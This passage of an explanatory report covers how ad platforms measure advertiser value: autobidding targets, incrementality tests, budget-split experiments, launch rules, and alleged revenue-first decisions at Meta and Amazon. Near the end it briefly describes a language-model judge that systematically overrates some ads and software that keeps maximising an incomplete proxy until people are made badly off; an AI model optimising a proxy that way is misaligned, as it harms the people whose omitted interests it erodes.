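An engineer who treats the target as the value of a sale would calculate a surplus of 130 × $20 − $2,600, which is zero. The result will be zero whenever the software spends up to the limit, however good or bad the auction is for the shop. Inferring the value from the bids, as in the previous section, overstates the surplus instead. The shop appears to have accepted extra sales at $37 each, which would put its surplus at about $2,170 or more, when the true figure is $1,300.

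The formula for the best bid shows why bids stop revealing value. In an auction where an ordinary buyer would do best to bid truthfully, Aggarwal and colleagues' result amounts to

bid in auction j = (T + 1/α) × qⱼ

where α is the number of extra conversions the software could get if it were allowed to exceed its spending limit by a dollar. The bid therefore depends on the target and on how expensive further conversions are. The advertiser's actual profit on a sale doesn't appear in it.

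Some advertisers may prefer to set a target. Aggarwal and colleagues summarise work by Perlroth and Mehta on platforms that can change the rules after seeing the bids, for example by raising a reserve price. On such a platform, an advertiser that wants to maximise profit does better with a target than with software that bids according to the advertiser's profit on each sale.

### When revenue looks like a measure of advertiser value

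If every advertiser spends up to its limit, the publisher's revenue equals the total of targets times conversions. Researchers use a closely related measure called liquid welfare, which counts each advertiser's stated value only up to its budget:

liquid welfare = sum over advertisers of min(budget, target × conversions)

Revenue can't exceed this total, and it equals the total when each advertiser reaches either its target or its budget. A team could therefore argue that revenue already measures how well advertisers are doing.

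That argument needs the target to equal the value of a conversion. Badanidiyuru (2026), in *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions*, makes this assumption explicitly. But *AiAds* (2019) derives the target from the return an advertiser requires:

target ≤ value of a sale × share of conversions that become sales ÷ (1 + required return)

If a sale is worth $300 to an advertiser and a tenth of enquiries become sales, an enquiry is worth $30. If the advertiser wants a 50 per cent return, it should pay at most $20 per enquiry. Another advertiser might also set a target of $20 when an enquiry is worth only $22 to it. If a new auction moves ten enquiries from the first advertiser to the second, revenue stays the same and true surplus falls by $80.

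Advertisers can also choose their targets strategically. Aggarwal and colleagues report that in a second-price auction, even an advertiser that cares only about conversions can gain by misreporting its target. In a model with two advertisers, *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) finds that for any result an advertiser could get by understating its target, some equilibrium with the true target is at least as good. But the bidding software may reach a different equilibrium, so an advertiser could still gain by understating its target.

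Automated bidding can also turn a revenue loss from a change into a gain. In the earlier example of two advertisers and a better click model, revenue fell from $200 to $160 because the price per click dropped from $2 to $1.33. Suppose both advertisers use software with a target of $2 per click. The software raises their bids by half, the price returns to $2, and the 120 clicks bring in $240. A test that ended before the software adjusted would record only the drop to $160.

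Badanidiyuru compared several types of auction and bidder, and found only three settings in which a more informative prediction model is sure not to reduce revenue or total value. In second-price auctions with target-cost bidders, better predictions can reduce both, so a team still has to simulate or test each change.

### Conversions, budgets and profit

Since surplus at the target is always zero, teams need another measure of advertiser results. Three are available:

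| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conversions at target | Conversions, if their average cost is within the target | Profit above the target, and savings below it |
| Value within budget | Total value of the conversions a fixed budget buys | Money left over |
| Profit per impression | (Value of conversions − cost) ÷ times the ad appeared | Changes in volume |

Counting conversions works well for an advertiser that always reaches its target. If a higher reserve price cuts a shop's sales from 130 to 110 while its average cost per sale stays at its $20 target, the count shows the loss. Surplus calculated at the target does not, because it is zero both before and after the change.

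For advertisers limited by their budgets, the team should count what the money buys. Suppose an advertiser with a $1,000 budget and a target of $20 per sale gets 60 sales before a price increase and 52 after it. It spends $1,000 both times, and its average cost stays below $20. Revenue and liquid welfare both stay at $1,000, even though the advertiser has lost eight sales. If a change instead delivers the same 60 sales for $800, liquid welfare is still $1,000 and the advertiser saves $200.

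Profit per impression includes both costs and results, but advertisers rarely tell a search engine their margins. Vattikonda, Dave and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Analysis of Search Advertising Strategies*, propose a substitute:

net acquisition benefit = conversions per impression − cost per impression ÷ λ

Here λ is the most an advertiser would pay for a conversion. It was estimated by dividing the advertiser's total bids on clicked ads by its conversions, which makes sense only if the advertiser chose those bids. If λ is set to the target instead, an advertiser that spends up to its limit again gets a score of zero. Average profit per impression can also fall while total profit rises. For example, a thousand impressions at 5 cents of profit each earn $50, while two thousand at 3 cents each earn $60.

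### Sales an ad gets credit for and sales it causes

All three measures depend on which sales count as results of the ad. Ad systems usually credit a sale to a recent click, but some of those buyers would have bought anyway. In an example from *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform* (2017), 3 per cent of the people who see an ad respond, but only 1 per cent respond because of it.

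Suppose 10,000 people see a shop's ad and 300 buy, while in an equally large random group that sees no ad, 200 buy. The ad caused 100 sales. Now suppose a new version of the auction shows the ad more often to people who search for the shop by name:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Ad spending | $6,000 | $7,200 |
| Sales credited to the ad | 300 | 360 |
| Sales that would have happened anyway | 200 | 270 |
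| Sales caused by the ad | 100 | 90 |
| Cost per credited sale | $20 | $20 |
| Cost per caused sale | $60 | $80 |

Under the new version, the shop pays more and sells less, even though the software meets its $20 target and recorded conversions rise by 20 per cent. If each sale earns the shop $30, its apparent profit rises from $3,000 to $3,600, but its actual loss grows from $3,000 to $4,500.

Large advertisers can misjudge what their search ads are worth. Vattikonda and colleagues cite a 2013 study that claimed eBay's search ads, which cost an estimated $51 million, were ineffective because people would have clicked on its unpaid results anyway.

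Credited sales can also be too low. Someone may see an ad on one site and buy the product on another, where the ad gets no credit. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) explains that an experiment that withholds ads from a random group avoids both errors because it compares total sales across all sites and stores. *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) recommends reporting the number of sales the ads caused and the cost of each, since a thousand extra sales are worth the same whether they are a 10 or a 100 per cent increase.

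Meta's Lift tests withhold ads in this way. Its A/B tests for advertisers compare two ads and have no group without ads. Burtch, Moakler and Gordon (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, warn that the delivery software may show the two ads to different kinds of people, so one ad may do better because of who saw it.

Platforms cannot run an experiment on every campaign, but they can use past experiments to predict the results for other campaigns. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, tested this with 2,226 experiments at Meta. On campaigns outside the training data, their model explained 88 per cent of the variation in conversions caused by ads per dollar spent, while crediting the last click within seven days explained 19 per cent. The difference was smaller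 for decisions. Those based on the model differed from those based on the experiment in 8 to 12 per cent of campaigns, compared with 12 to 20 per cent for last-click credit.

An ad can also give one advertiser a sale that another would have made. When the app store that Rashid and Yoganarasimhan studied showed six ads instead of one, total installs from ads and unpaid results fell. The extra ads may have increased installs for the companies that bought them, but not for app makers as a group.

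### Retention, budgets and complaints

A platform can also judge advertisers' satisfaction by how their spending changes. *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* (2016) describes an advertiser that tries a Yahoo product with a small budget, then spends more if it is happy with the return and withdraws if it isn't. This measure has the advantage of reflecting what the advertiser knows about its own business.

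But budgets change for many reasons. A toy shop spends more in December, and a company that needs 50 sales a week may have to raise its budget because each sale has become more expensive. A lower target can mean that an advertiser is disappointed, or just that its profit margin has shrunk.

Departures are also hard to interpret, because new advertisers often expect too much. Mela, Roos and Sousa (2025), in *Advertiser Learning in Direct Advertising Markets*, studied fixed-price ads on blogs between 2006 and 2009. Advertisers tried many sites before settling on a few. From these choices, the researchers inferred that the median advertiser expected 0.177 per cent of impressions on a new site to lead to a click, about four times the actual median of 0.045 per cent. A typical purchase cost $800 and ran for a week, so learning a site's real click rate was expensive. On a platform with many new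 advertisers, a high departure rate may therefore reflect mistaken expectations and be weak evidence about a recent change. Comparing advertisers that joined at the same time reduces this problem.

Advertisers may also stay because they have no good alternative, which a US court found was true of Google's search advertisers. In that case, their complaints are more informative than their continued spending. Complaints can reveal a specific fault, such as a misleading report, but a large advertiser with an account manager can complain far more easily than a small shop. Many advertisers can't tell whether their costs rose because of a new auction rule or a new competitor.

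Surveys can reach the quieter advertisers, but the answers depend on who at the company replies. Aggarwal and colleagues describe companies in which one department sets the goals and another runs the campaigns, and the two have slightly different interests. An employee responsible for meeting the $20 target may be delighted with the new auction in the last table, even though the shop's owner is losing more money than before.

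In an ordinary A/B test, none of this evidence can show which version advertisers prefer, because each advertiser takes part in both halves. To compare advertisers' reactions, the platform has to assign the advertisers themselves to different versions.

### How the two groups interfere

Suppose an experiment splits advertisers into two halves that each make 1,000 sales, and engineers give one half a new bidding tool. The tool bids more aggressively and takes 100 sales from the other half. Advertisers with the tool now make 1,100 sales, 22 per cent more than the 900 made by those without it. If everyone then gets the tool, total sales may stay at 2,000 while prices rise.

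Splitting users between the old and new versions can give misleading results if both halves draw on the same advertiser budgets. Liu, Mao and Kang (2020), in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, describe an advertiser that already spends its whole $100 budget on ads that cost $20 each. LinkedIn, where they worked, then improves how it matches ads to members. If four of the five ads now go to members on the new version, that half brings in $80 and the other half $20. The new version appears to bring in four times as much revenue, but launching it to everyone would still bring in $100 from this advertiser.

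One alternative is a switchback test, in which the whole market alternates between versions. Advertisers don't compete across versions, but money they spend under one version is no longer available under the next. The test also yields only one observation per period, and periods may have to last a day or a week.

### Splitting each advertiser's budget

LinkedIn's solution is to create two smaller copies of the market:

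1. Divide the users at random into two groups.
2. Divide every campaign's budget in the same proportions.
3. Make two copies of each campaign with the same settings, and let each copy bid only for its own group of users.
4. Track spending and adjust bids separately for each copy.
5. Choose one group at random to get the new version.

The $100 advertiser now has $50 for each group, so the new version can't take money from the old one. The estimated effect on the full market is

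effect = (result with new version ÷ its share of users) − (result with old version ÷ its share of users)

An experiment can measure revenue or the conversions each advertiser gets for its money. Measuring conversions is useful when advertisers spend their whole budgets, because a better matching system may bring them more customers without changing revenue.

The design assumes that what happens in one group does not affect the other, and that a campaign with half the budget and half the audience behaves, per user, like the original. Liu and colleagues prove that if both assumptions hold, the estimate from an equal split is right on average. The second assumption fails for very small campaigns. In LinkedIn's example, a $100 budget can buy five $20 ads, but each $50 half can buy only two, which leaves a total of $20 unspent. The effect would be very small for a campaign that buys thousands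 of ads.

Liu and colleagues compared the designs in two marketplaces. For an effect that a budget-split test would detect 80 per cent of the time, the chances of detection were:

| Design | Marketplace 1 | Marketplace 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget split | 80% | 80% |
| Different campaigns on each version | 5.2% | 12% |
| Switchback | 5.1% | 5.2% |

A test at this significance level gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed, so the switchback tests were almost useless here. Splitting campaigns does badly partly because budgets vary so much, as *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) notes, so a few large campaigns can land on the same side of the split. At LinkedIn, budget splits detected losses worth millions of dollars a year that campaign-level tests had missed.

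Ordinary user-level tests had enough data but usually overestimated effects by one to two times. A later version of the paper, *Trustworthy and Powerful Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, puts the bias at up to 230 per cent of the effect, so a true gain of 1 per cent could look like 3.3 per cent. These figures treat the budget-split result as the truth, so they depend on its two assumptions. A model in *Near-Optimal Experimental Design Under the Budget Constraint in Online Platforms* (Guo, Kong and colleagues, 2023) supports the general pattern, and its bias is smaller when budgets are larger.

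The food-delivery company DoorDash uses budget A/B tests to compare ways of spreading a restaurant's budget over the day. If two versions shared $400, one that spends as fast as possible might use up the money before a slower one could spend much, so each version gets its own $200 (Joy, 2025, *How DoorDash Ads keep consumers first with budget A/B experimentation*). DoorDash can detect effects six to seven times smaller this way than with switchback tests. However, many restaurants have budgets so small that a single order uses up a large part of them, which limits how far the company can divide them.

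A variation of the design can measure how many sales the ads cause. *Valid and Unobtrusive Measurement of Returns to Advertising through Asymmetric Budget Split* (2022) gives the two groups of users unequal budgets. Suppose two groups of equal size get $600 and $400, and the first buys five more items in total, including purchases not credited to any ad. The extra $200 then caused five sales, at $40 of advertising spend each. An advertiser could compare this figure with its profit per sale, without relying on the target or the credited conversions.

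### Remaining links between the two markets

Automated bidding can let a change in one test group affect the other, even when each group has its own budget. Suppose the bidding software uses only an advertiser's combined results and targets a cost per sale of $20. A new version of the auction raises the cost per sale to $24 in one group, while it stays at $20 in the other. If both groups have equal sales, the combined average is $22, so the software cuts bids in both. The group with the old version then loses sales because of a change made only in the other group.

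*Scaling Reliable Experimentation in a Two-Sided AdTech Marketplace* (Restelli and Garcia Alvarado, 2026) reports this kind of interference at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where software, and sometimes staff, adjust budgets and bids according to the combined results. The models that predict clicks and sales also train on data from the previous 7 and 28 days, so a new version's early predictions are based partly on data from the old one. *BAFF* (2026) tries to filter such contaminated training data, but its test uses a simulated auction.

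Running several experiments at once splits each campaign's budget further. Two experiments, each with two versions, require four budgets per campaign. Zalando, which uses this design, ran 8 experiments in 2023, before it split budgets, and more than 60 in 2025.

Meta has instead tried using software to group advertisers that often compete for the same users, then running a separate budget-split test within each group. Liao, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria*, compared this method with standard budget splits in 99 pairs of experiments. The two methods agreed on whether the effect was positive, negative or neutral in 75 per cent of cases. Because some results differ by chance, the highest agreement they could expect at their confidence level was 81.5 per cent. The method therefore seems good enough for many decisions, though some advertisers still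 compete across groups.

Isolation can also change the market being measured. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, describe tests on a short-video platform that used the same recommendation policy throughout. When they cut the share of creators available to a group of viewers from 70 to 10 per cent, viewing time for new, unfamiliar content fell by 12.3 per cent. A budget split keeps every advertiser in both markets, so it shouldn't reduce the choice of ads in the same way. But if the split distorted both halves equally, they would still look identical, so a team should also compare them with unsplit traffic.

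### Keeping competitors on the same version

A budget split doesn't show how advertisers would react over several months, because each advertiser still experiences both versions. Yu (2026) uses this design in *Causal Inference on Stopped Random Walks in Online Advertising* to estimate the long-term revenue from different reserve prices. In the model, the length of users' visits can vary and bids can depend on the remaining budget. But it assumes that advertisers keep the same bidding strategy, so it can't predict whether an advertiser will lower its target or leave.

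To observe those reactions, a platform can put whole groups of competing advertisers on the same version. *LACRM* (2026) describes two such experiments in e-commerce advertising, each with about 100,000 advertisers in 200 groups. One gave half the groups a bidding policy that accounts for which advertisers compete with each other. The other gave half the groups a new way of distributing promotional ad credits, with the same total credit budget as the existing one. If a platform kept such groups in place long enough, it could compare how many advertisers stayed and how much they spent. But 100,000 advertisers in 200 groups provide far less information than 100,000 independent ones, and advertisers that compete across groups can still take sales from each other.

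## Combining the measures in a decision

After a test, a team may have estimates of revenue, ad relevance, advertiser surplus and several behavioural signals. Often some improve while others get worse, so the team needs a rule for deciding whether to launch the change. It can take a weighted sum of the measures, maximise one while keeping the others above set limits, or reject any change that makes one of them fall too far.

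Suppose a team has tested four changes:

| Change | Revenue | Advertiser surplus | Ad relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher reserve price | +5% | −6% | 0% |
| Extra ad slot | +7% | +3% | −5% |
| Better click model | −1% | +4% | +2% |
| Retuned scores | +2% | 0% | +1% |

With weights of 0.6 for revenue and 0.2 each for surplus and relevance, the extra ad slot scores highest. With 0.2 for revenue and 0.4 for each of the others, the better click model does. If the team maximises revenue without letting surplus or relevance fall, it picks the retuned scores. Vetoing any fall of more than 2 per cent rules out the higher reserve and the extra slot, but the team still has to choose between the other two.

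### What the weights do to the auction

A publisher can build the weights into the auction itself. Bachrach, Ceppi and colleagues (2014), in *Optimising Trade-offs Among Stakeholders in Ad Auctions*, worked out which auction maximises

objective = α × revenue + β × welfare + γ × clicks

Clicks stand in for the interests of users, and welfare for those of advertisers. Welfare here means advertisement value, or revenue plus surplus, so the objective is the same as

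(α + β) × revenue + β × surplus + γ × clicks

None of the weights can be negative, so a dollar of revenue always counts for at least as much as a dollar of surplus. A pure price rise therefore never lowers the objective, and raises it whenever α is above zero. A publisher that wants to discourage such price rises would have to give surplus more weight than revenue, which this model doesn't allow.

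The best auction ranks ads by

click probability × (α × φ(v) + β × v + γ)

where v is the value of a click to the advertiser. The term φ(v) is what economists call the virtual value. It is lower than v because the publisher doesn't know each advertiser's value and can't charge all of it:

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) ÷ f(v)

F(v) is the share of advertisers with a value below v, and f(v) is the density of values at v. If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $4, φ(v) is 2v − 4. The publisher shows an ad only if the expression in brackets is positive, which gives a reserve price per click of

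reserve = (4α − γ) ÷ (2α + β)

A publisher that cares only about revenue sets the reserve price at $2. If it gives total value the same weight as revenue, the reserve drops to $1.33. If it also counts each click as worth $1 to users, the reserve drops to $1.

The seller has a financial reason to give advertisers some weight. Bachrach and colleagues cite a classic result in auction theory that, in some cases, attracting one more bidder is worth as much to the seller as perfectly optimising the auction for revenue.

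### A constraint implies a set of weights

Few people could say what γ should be. Bachrach and colleagues think it may be more natural to ask how to make the system 1 per cent better for users without losing revenue. The problem then becomes maximising one measure under a constraint on another.

Setting constraints on revenue, welfare and clicks is provably equivalent to weighting them. If an auction is the best one that satisfies a set of constraints, it is also the best unconstrained auction for some set of weights.

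To see why, suppose each keyword attracts a single advertiser, with a value per click between $0 and $4 as before. If every ad appeared, they would get 100 clicks in total. The advertiser pays the reserve price, or doesn't appear if a click is worth less to it than that:

| Reserve | Clicks | Revenue | Advertisement value | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50 | $100 | $150 | $50 |
| $1 | 75 | $75 | $187.50 | $112.50 |
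| $0 | 100 | $0 | $200 | $200 |

A publisher that maximises revenue chooses a reserve of $2. If it also requires at least 75 clicks, it must choose $1. The formula gives the same $1 reserve when revenue has a weight of 1 and each click has a weight of $2, because (4 − 2) ÷ 2 is 1. The click weight equals the constraint's marginal cost, so raising the minimum from 75 clicks to 76 would lose the publisher about $2 of revenue.

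A team that sets a constraint has therefore given each click a weight in dollars, even if it never calculates that weight. It's worth calculating, because the result may look absurd. The weight also changes with the market. If the values of clicks doubled before Christmas, the same minimum of 75 clicks would imply a weight of $4 per click.

The equivalence applies when a publisher designing an auction can choose any setting or mix several at random, but it can fail when a team is choosing among a few finished versions. Suppose one version gains 10 points on revenue and nothing on relevance, another gains 10 on relevance and nothing on revenue, and a compromise gains 4 on each. A team that maximises revenue and requires at least 3 points of relevance would pick the compromise, but no set of weights would rank it first, because one of the extreme versions always scores higher. If the team could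 run each extreme version on half of the pages, it would gain 5 points on both measures, which is better than the compromise.

### Vetoes and small losses

A veto is easy to explain, and it blocks any change that lowers relevance too much, however much revenue the change adds. But it applies to each change separately, so small losses can accumulate. If the limit is a fall of 1 per cent, twenty launches that each lower relevance by 0.5 per cent will all pass, and together they will lower it by 9.5 per cent. Comparing each new version with a fixed starting point, instead of with last month's system, prevents this.

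Using more measures also raises the risk of blocking a harmless change by chance. If a team vetoes a change whenever any of ten measures shows harm, and each measure has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, it will block about 40 per cent of harmless changes, assuming the errors are independent.

Many teams would veto a change only if the fall is statistically significant, which makes harmful changes more likely to pass when the test is small. Suppose surplus falls by an estimated 0.5 per cent, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points either way. The fall isn't significant, so the change passes, though the true loss could be 2.5 per cent. A safer rule is to launch only if the whole confidence interval lies above the limit. With a limit of −1 per cent and the same estimate, the team would need to cut its margin of error to half a point, which takes about sixteen times as much data. The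 team may not be able to collect enough data on surplus, and would then have to accept either more risk or fewer launches.

### Why limit the number of ads

In the formula for the reserve price, a higher weight on clicks lowers the reserve, so more ads appear, even though the weight is meant to benefit users. Bachrach and colleagues recognise this problem, and point out that counting clicks treats a deceptive ad as good for the people it tricks into clicking. They therefore also consider limiting the average number of ads per search, assuming that users would generally prefer fewer, better-targeted ads.

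For pages with one ad slot, they prove that the best way to meet such a limit is to subtract an amount from every ad's score and show only the ads whose scores are still positive. The amount is the same for every search term, apart from an adjustment for how noticeable the slot is. In practice, this sets a minimum rank-score. Earlier studies had found that a minimum rank-score was a worse way to raise revenue than a minimum price per click.

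The researchers tested this by replaying past Bing auctions under different rules, with the bids fixed. For a keyword with more than 500 bidders, the rules earned similar amounts, except that the minimum rank-score earned more when few ads appeared. For a keyword with fewer than ten bidders, the minimum rank-score kept revenue almost constant however many ads appeared, so it earned more than the other rules with few ads and less with many.

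In a sample from a week of traffic across all keywords, the best rule depended on the goal. For a given number of ads, the minimum rank-score produced the most clicks, while a reserve price per click produced the most revenue over most of the range. Revenue kept rising with the reserve price until that price was very high, as we'd expect in a replay where advertisers can't lower their bids or leave.

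A limit on the number of ads doesn't target deceptive ads. Like a higher reserve price, it would remove the honest ads A and B before the deceptive ad C.

### Tuning Bing's auction for advertisement value

Bottou and colleagues used an objective with a constraint to tune two of Bing's settings, the squashing exponent and the reserve price for mainline ads. Over four weeks, they varied both at random and collected data on 12 million pages. They then reweighted the data to estimate what would have happened under other settings.

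They looked for the settings that would maximise estimated advertisement value, rather than revenue, subject to a cap on the average number of mainline ads per page. The settings could differ between groups of similar queries, but the cap applied to all the groups together, so the system could remove ads from searches where they were worth little and add them where they were worth more. For one group, the plotted estimates of value range from 164 to 169 in arbitrary units, so the choice of settings changed the estimated value by about 3 per cent.

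The cap protects users from a page crowded with ads, at least on average. Maximising value instead of revenue protects advertisers. A price rise that leaves the ads and clicks unchanged only moves money from advertisers' surplus to revenue, so it doesn't change the value being maximised and the tuning software won't select for it.

It has no reason to avoid them either. Suppose new settings bring an advertiser slightly more clicks at a higher price, with the same number of ads on the page:

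| | Clicks | Price per click | Advertisement value | Revenue | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old settings | 100 | $1.50 | $250 | $150 | $100 |
| New settings | 104 | $1.75 | $260 | $182 | $78 |

Under the new settings in the table, value rises by 4 per cent but the advertiser loses 22 per cent of its surplus. Bottou and colleagues say only that their criterion is "less likely to simply raise the prices without improving the ads", and call it a heuristic proxy for the publisher's future revenue. A team that wants to rule out the new settings needs a separate constraint on surplus, which requires a good estimate of what clicks are worth to advertisers.

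### Charging ads for the clicks they cost later

An annoying ad reduces the publisher's future income by making people less willing to click on other ads. The publisher can estimate this loss and subtract it from the ad's score:

score = bid × click probability − expected loss of future revenue

Take the honest ad A, which bids $2 and has a click probability of 0.10, and the deceptive ad C, which bids $1.60 and has a click probability of 0.20. In the earlier example, 20 per cent of A's visitors and 70 per cent of C's came straight back. Suppose each of these disappointed visitors costs the publisher $1.20 in later clicks:

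| | Usual score | Expected loss | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.20 | 0.10 × 0.20 × $1.20 = 0.024 | 0.176 |
| C, deceptive | 0.32 | 0.20 × 0.70 × $1.20 = 0.168 | 0.152 |

A now wins. C could win the slot back by bidding more than $1.72, but 84 cents of the price of each click would cover the damage its ad does. An advertiser in C's position can also save money by making its ad more honest, an incentive that a cap on the number of ads doesn't provide.

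The $1.20 is hard to estimate. Bottou and colleagues consider it practically impossible to model several weeks of auctions at once, so the estimate has to come from long experiments, like those used to build Google's long-term model.

The charge also covers only what the publisher loses. If C steals $500 from a visitor who never connects the theft with the search engine, the publisher may lose nothing, in which case the right charge under this formula is zero. Any charge that C does pay goes to the publisher rather than the victim.

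### Meta's limits on blocking scam ads

Meta has tried charging suspected scammers more. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* republishes Reuters stories from late 2025 that use internal documents to describe how the company weighed scam ads against revenue.

Before each auction, Meta's software estimates the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans the advertiser only if the software is at least 95 per cent certain. If blocking and doing nothing were the only choices, a threshold of 95 per cent would make sense only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser were 19 times as bad as letting a scammer carry on, since

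0.95 × harm from a scammer = 0.05 × harm from a wrongful ban

Meta's third option for advertisers below the threshold is to charge them higher prices, which it calls "penalty bids". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that in tests, reports of scams fell and ad revenue dropped slightly. If so, the penalty helped, but a fraudster who takes thousands of dollars from each victim can afford a high price per click.

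According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers also could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million. The limit included revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake, as well as revenue lost from blocking scams. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager wrote. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

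In this arrangement, revenue is protected, and the team may improve users' safety only as long as revenue holds up. The 10 per cent of revenue that Meta had projected from ads for scams and banned goods is about 67 times the limit. This comparison exaggerates how tight the limit was, because when an ad is blocked, another replaces it and recovers some of the lost revenue. Meta also calls the projection "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. The company planned to cut the share to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025.

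The loss of revenue could apparently also be enough to rule out an action. In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had run $28 million of ads in a month that broke the company's rules. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts that had special protection through large agencies that work with Meta. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads. Meta said that these numbers weren't final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

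Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams", and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. User reports are a weak measure of fraud, for the reasons given earlier, but a fall that large is hard to dismiss without knowing whether users' reporting habits changed.

Courts are now considering whether any of this was illegal. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists suits by the Consumer Federation of America in April and California's Santa Clara County in May. The county alleges that Meta makes money from deception by charging suspected scammers higher prices, according to the law firm Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann (2026). On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, according to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent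 advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office. The state wants penalties, money back for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor. Meta calls the suit "unfounded" and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year, according to *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026).

Meta has had some success against private plaintiffs. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams because federal securities law barred the claims, a ground unrelated to whether Meta's thresholds were reasonable (Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that, in an appeal by Facebook users who lost money, the company argues that its terms of service don't promise "the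 impossible task" of keeping all misleading content away from users.

### Irrelevant ads at Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges in its antitrust complaint that Amazon knowingly made its search results worse. It says Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told executives at a key meeting to "accept more defects" in order to show more ads. A "defect" was an ad with little or no relevance to the search, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Flooded Search Results With Irrelevant Sponsored Ads, FTC Alleges*.

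The complaint's explanation, quoted by Fortune (2023), is that ad revenue "eclipsed the revenue lost by degrading consumers' shopping experience". If the allegation is true, Amazon compared the gain from ads with the loss of sales and found that the ads made more money, so it wasn't misled by a short test. As with the rule that a Google employee suggested for the number of ads, shoppers' experience counts only to the extent that they buy less. To change the decision, Amazon would have needed a separate limit on irrelevant ads or a weight on relevance for its own sake, not a better estimate of lost sales.

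Amazon denies breaking the law. When the FTC sued in September 2023, its general counsel, David Zapolsky, called the suit "wrong on the facts and the law". No court has yet ruled on the claims about ads. Both sides filed their final pretrial answers in November 2026, and a judge in Seattle is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027 (Rhodes 2026, *Price Fixing*). The trial may start later, because the two sides disagree about whether to move the date after delays in a related California case (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

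In a separate suit in 2026, the FTC and 22 states accused Amazon of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion through the way it set ad prices, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. Together, the two suits allege harm to shoppers and advertisers that would have appeared as gains in revenue.

### Why a proxy gets worse when a team optimises it

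A company can choose sensible weights and limits and still make bad decisions, because a proxy for satisfaction may stop being accurate once people start trying to raise it.

Part of the reason is that the version with the best score tends to be the one with the luckiest error. Suppose a team tests 20 versions that have no real effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point. The best of them will appear to gain about 1.9 per cent on average. If real effects do vary between versions, and the errors are random, then on average

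real effect = measured effect × real variance ÷ (real variance + error variance)

If the real effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the errors stay the same, the share is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. A version that appears to gain 2 per cent then really gains about 0.4 per cent.

Bottou and colleagues warn that a search for the best settings tends to pick ones with little data and an estimate that happens to be too high. Their tuning method therefore maximises the lower end of the range of plausible results rather than the estimate itself. The ranges also have to be wide enough to hold for all the candidates at once. For 20 candidates, a simple correction uses 3.0 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96.

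Repeating the test on the winning version removes errors due to chance, but not errors built into the proxy. If a language-model judge overrates ads that repeat the words of the query, it will overrate them again in the repeat test. Suppose that such errors vary as much as real usefulness does among the ads a system could show. By the formula, half of the apparent advantage of the highest-graded ads is then error, and grading them again with the same judge will produce the same apparent advantage.

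A proxy can also be perfectly accurate and still do harm by leaving something out. Suppose a company divides ten engineers between raising revenue, improving relevance and catching fraud, and the benefit of each is the square root of the number of engineers. The company measures only revenue and relevance:

| Engineers on revenue, relevance and fraud | Measured benefit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
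| 2, 3, 5 | 3.15 | 5.38 |
| 3, 3, 4 | 3.46 | 5.46 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

At first, both columns rise, and the company would be right to think its measures were working. Then the total falls, slowly and then quickly, while the measured benefit keeps improving. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value many features of the world, and because resources are limited, more of one feature leaves less for others. They give conditions under which software that keeps maximising a proxy for only some of these features eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off. Updating the proxy repeatedly helps, as does preventing the software from changing the features that the proxy omits.

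The Reuters stories republished by the Pulitzer Prizes describe a situation similar to the last rows of the table. In 2022, Meta treated scam ads as a "low severity" user-experience problem. By 2023, it had laid off everyone on the team handling advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands, and had told safety staff to limit their use of computing power, which was needed for virtual reality and AI. Meta says it has since greatly increased the number of people working on scam ads.

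Advertisers adapt as well. According to the same stories, an industry of specialists in China studies the weaknesses in Meta's enforcement and writes ads that get past it, and a banned advertiser can return under a new account. When Taiwan made Meta verify advertisers, ads that Meta blocked there appeared more often in other countries. A team that measured scams only in Taiwan would have overstated the benefit of verification.

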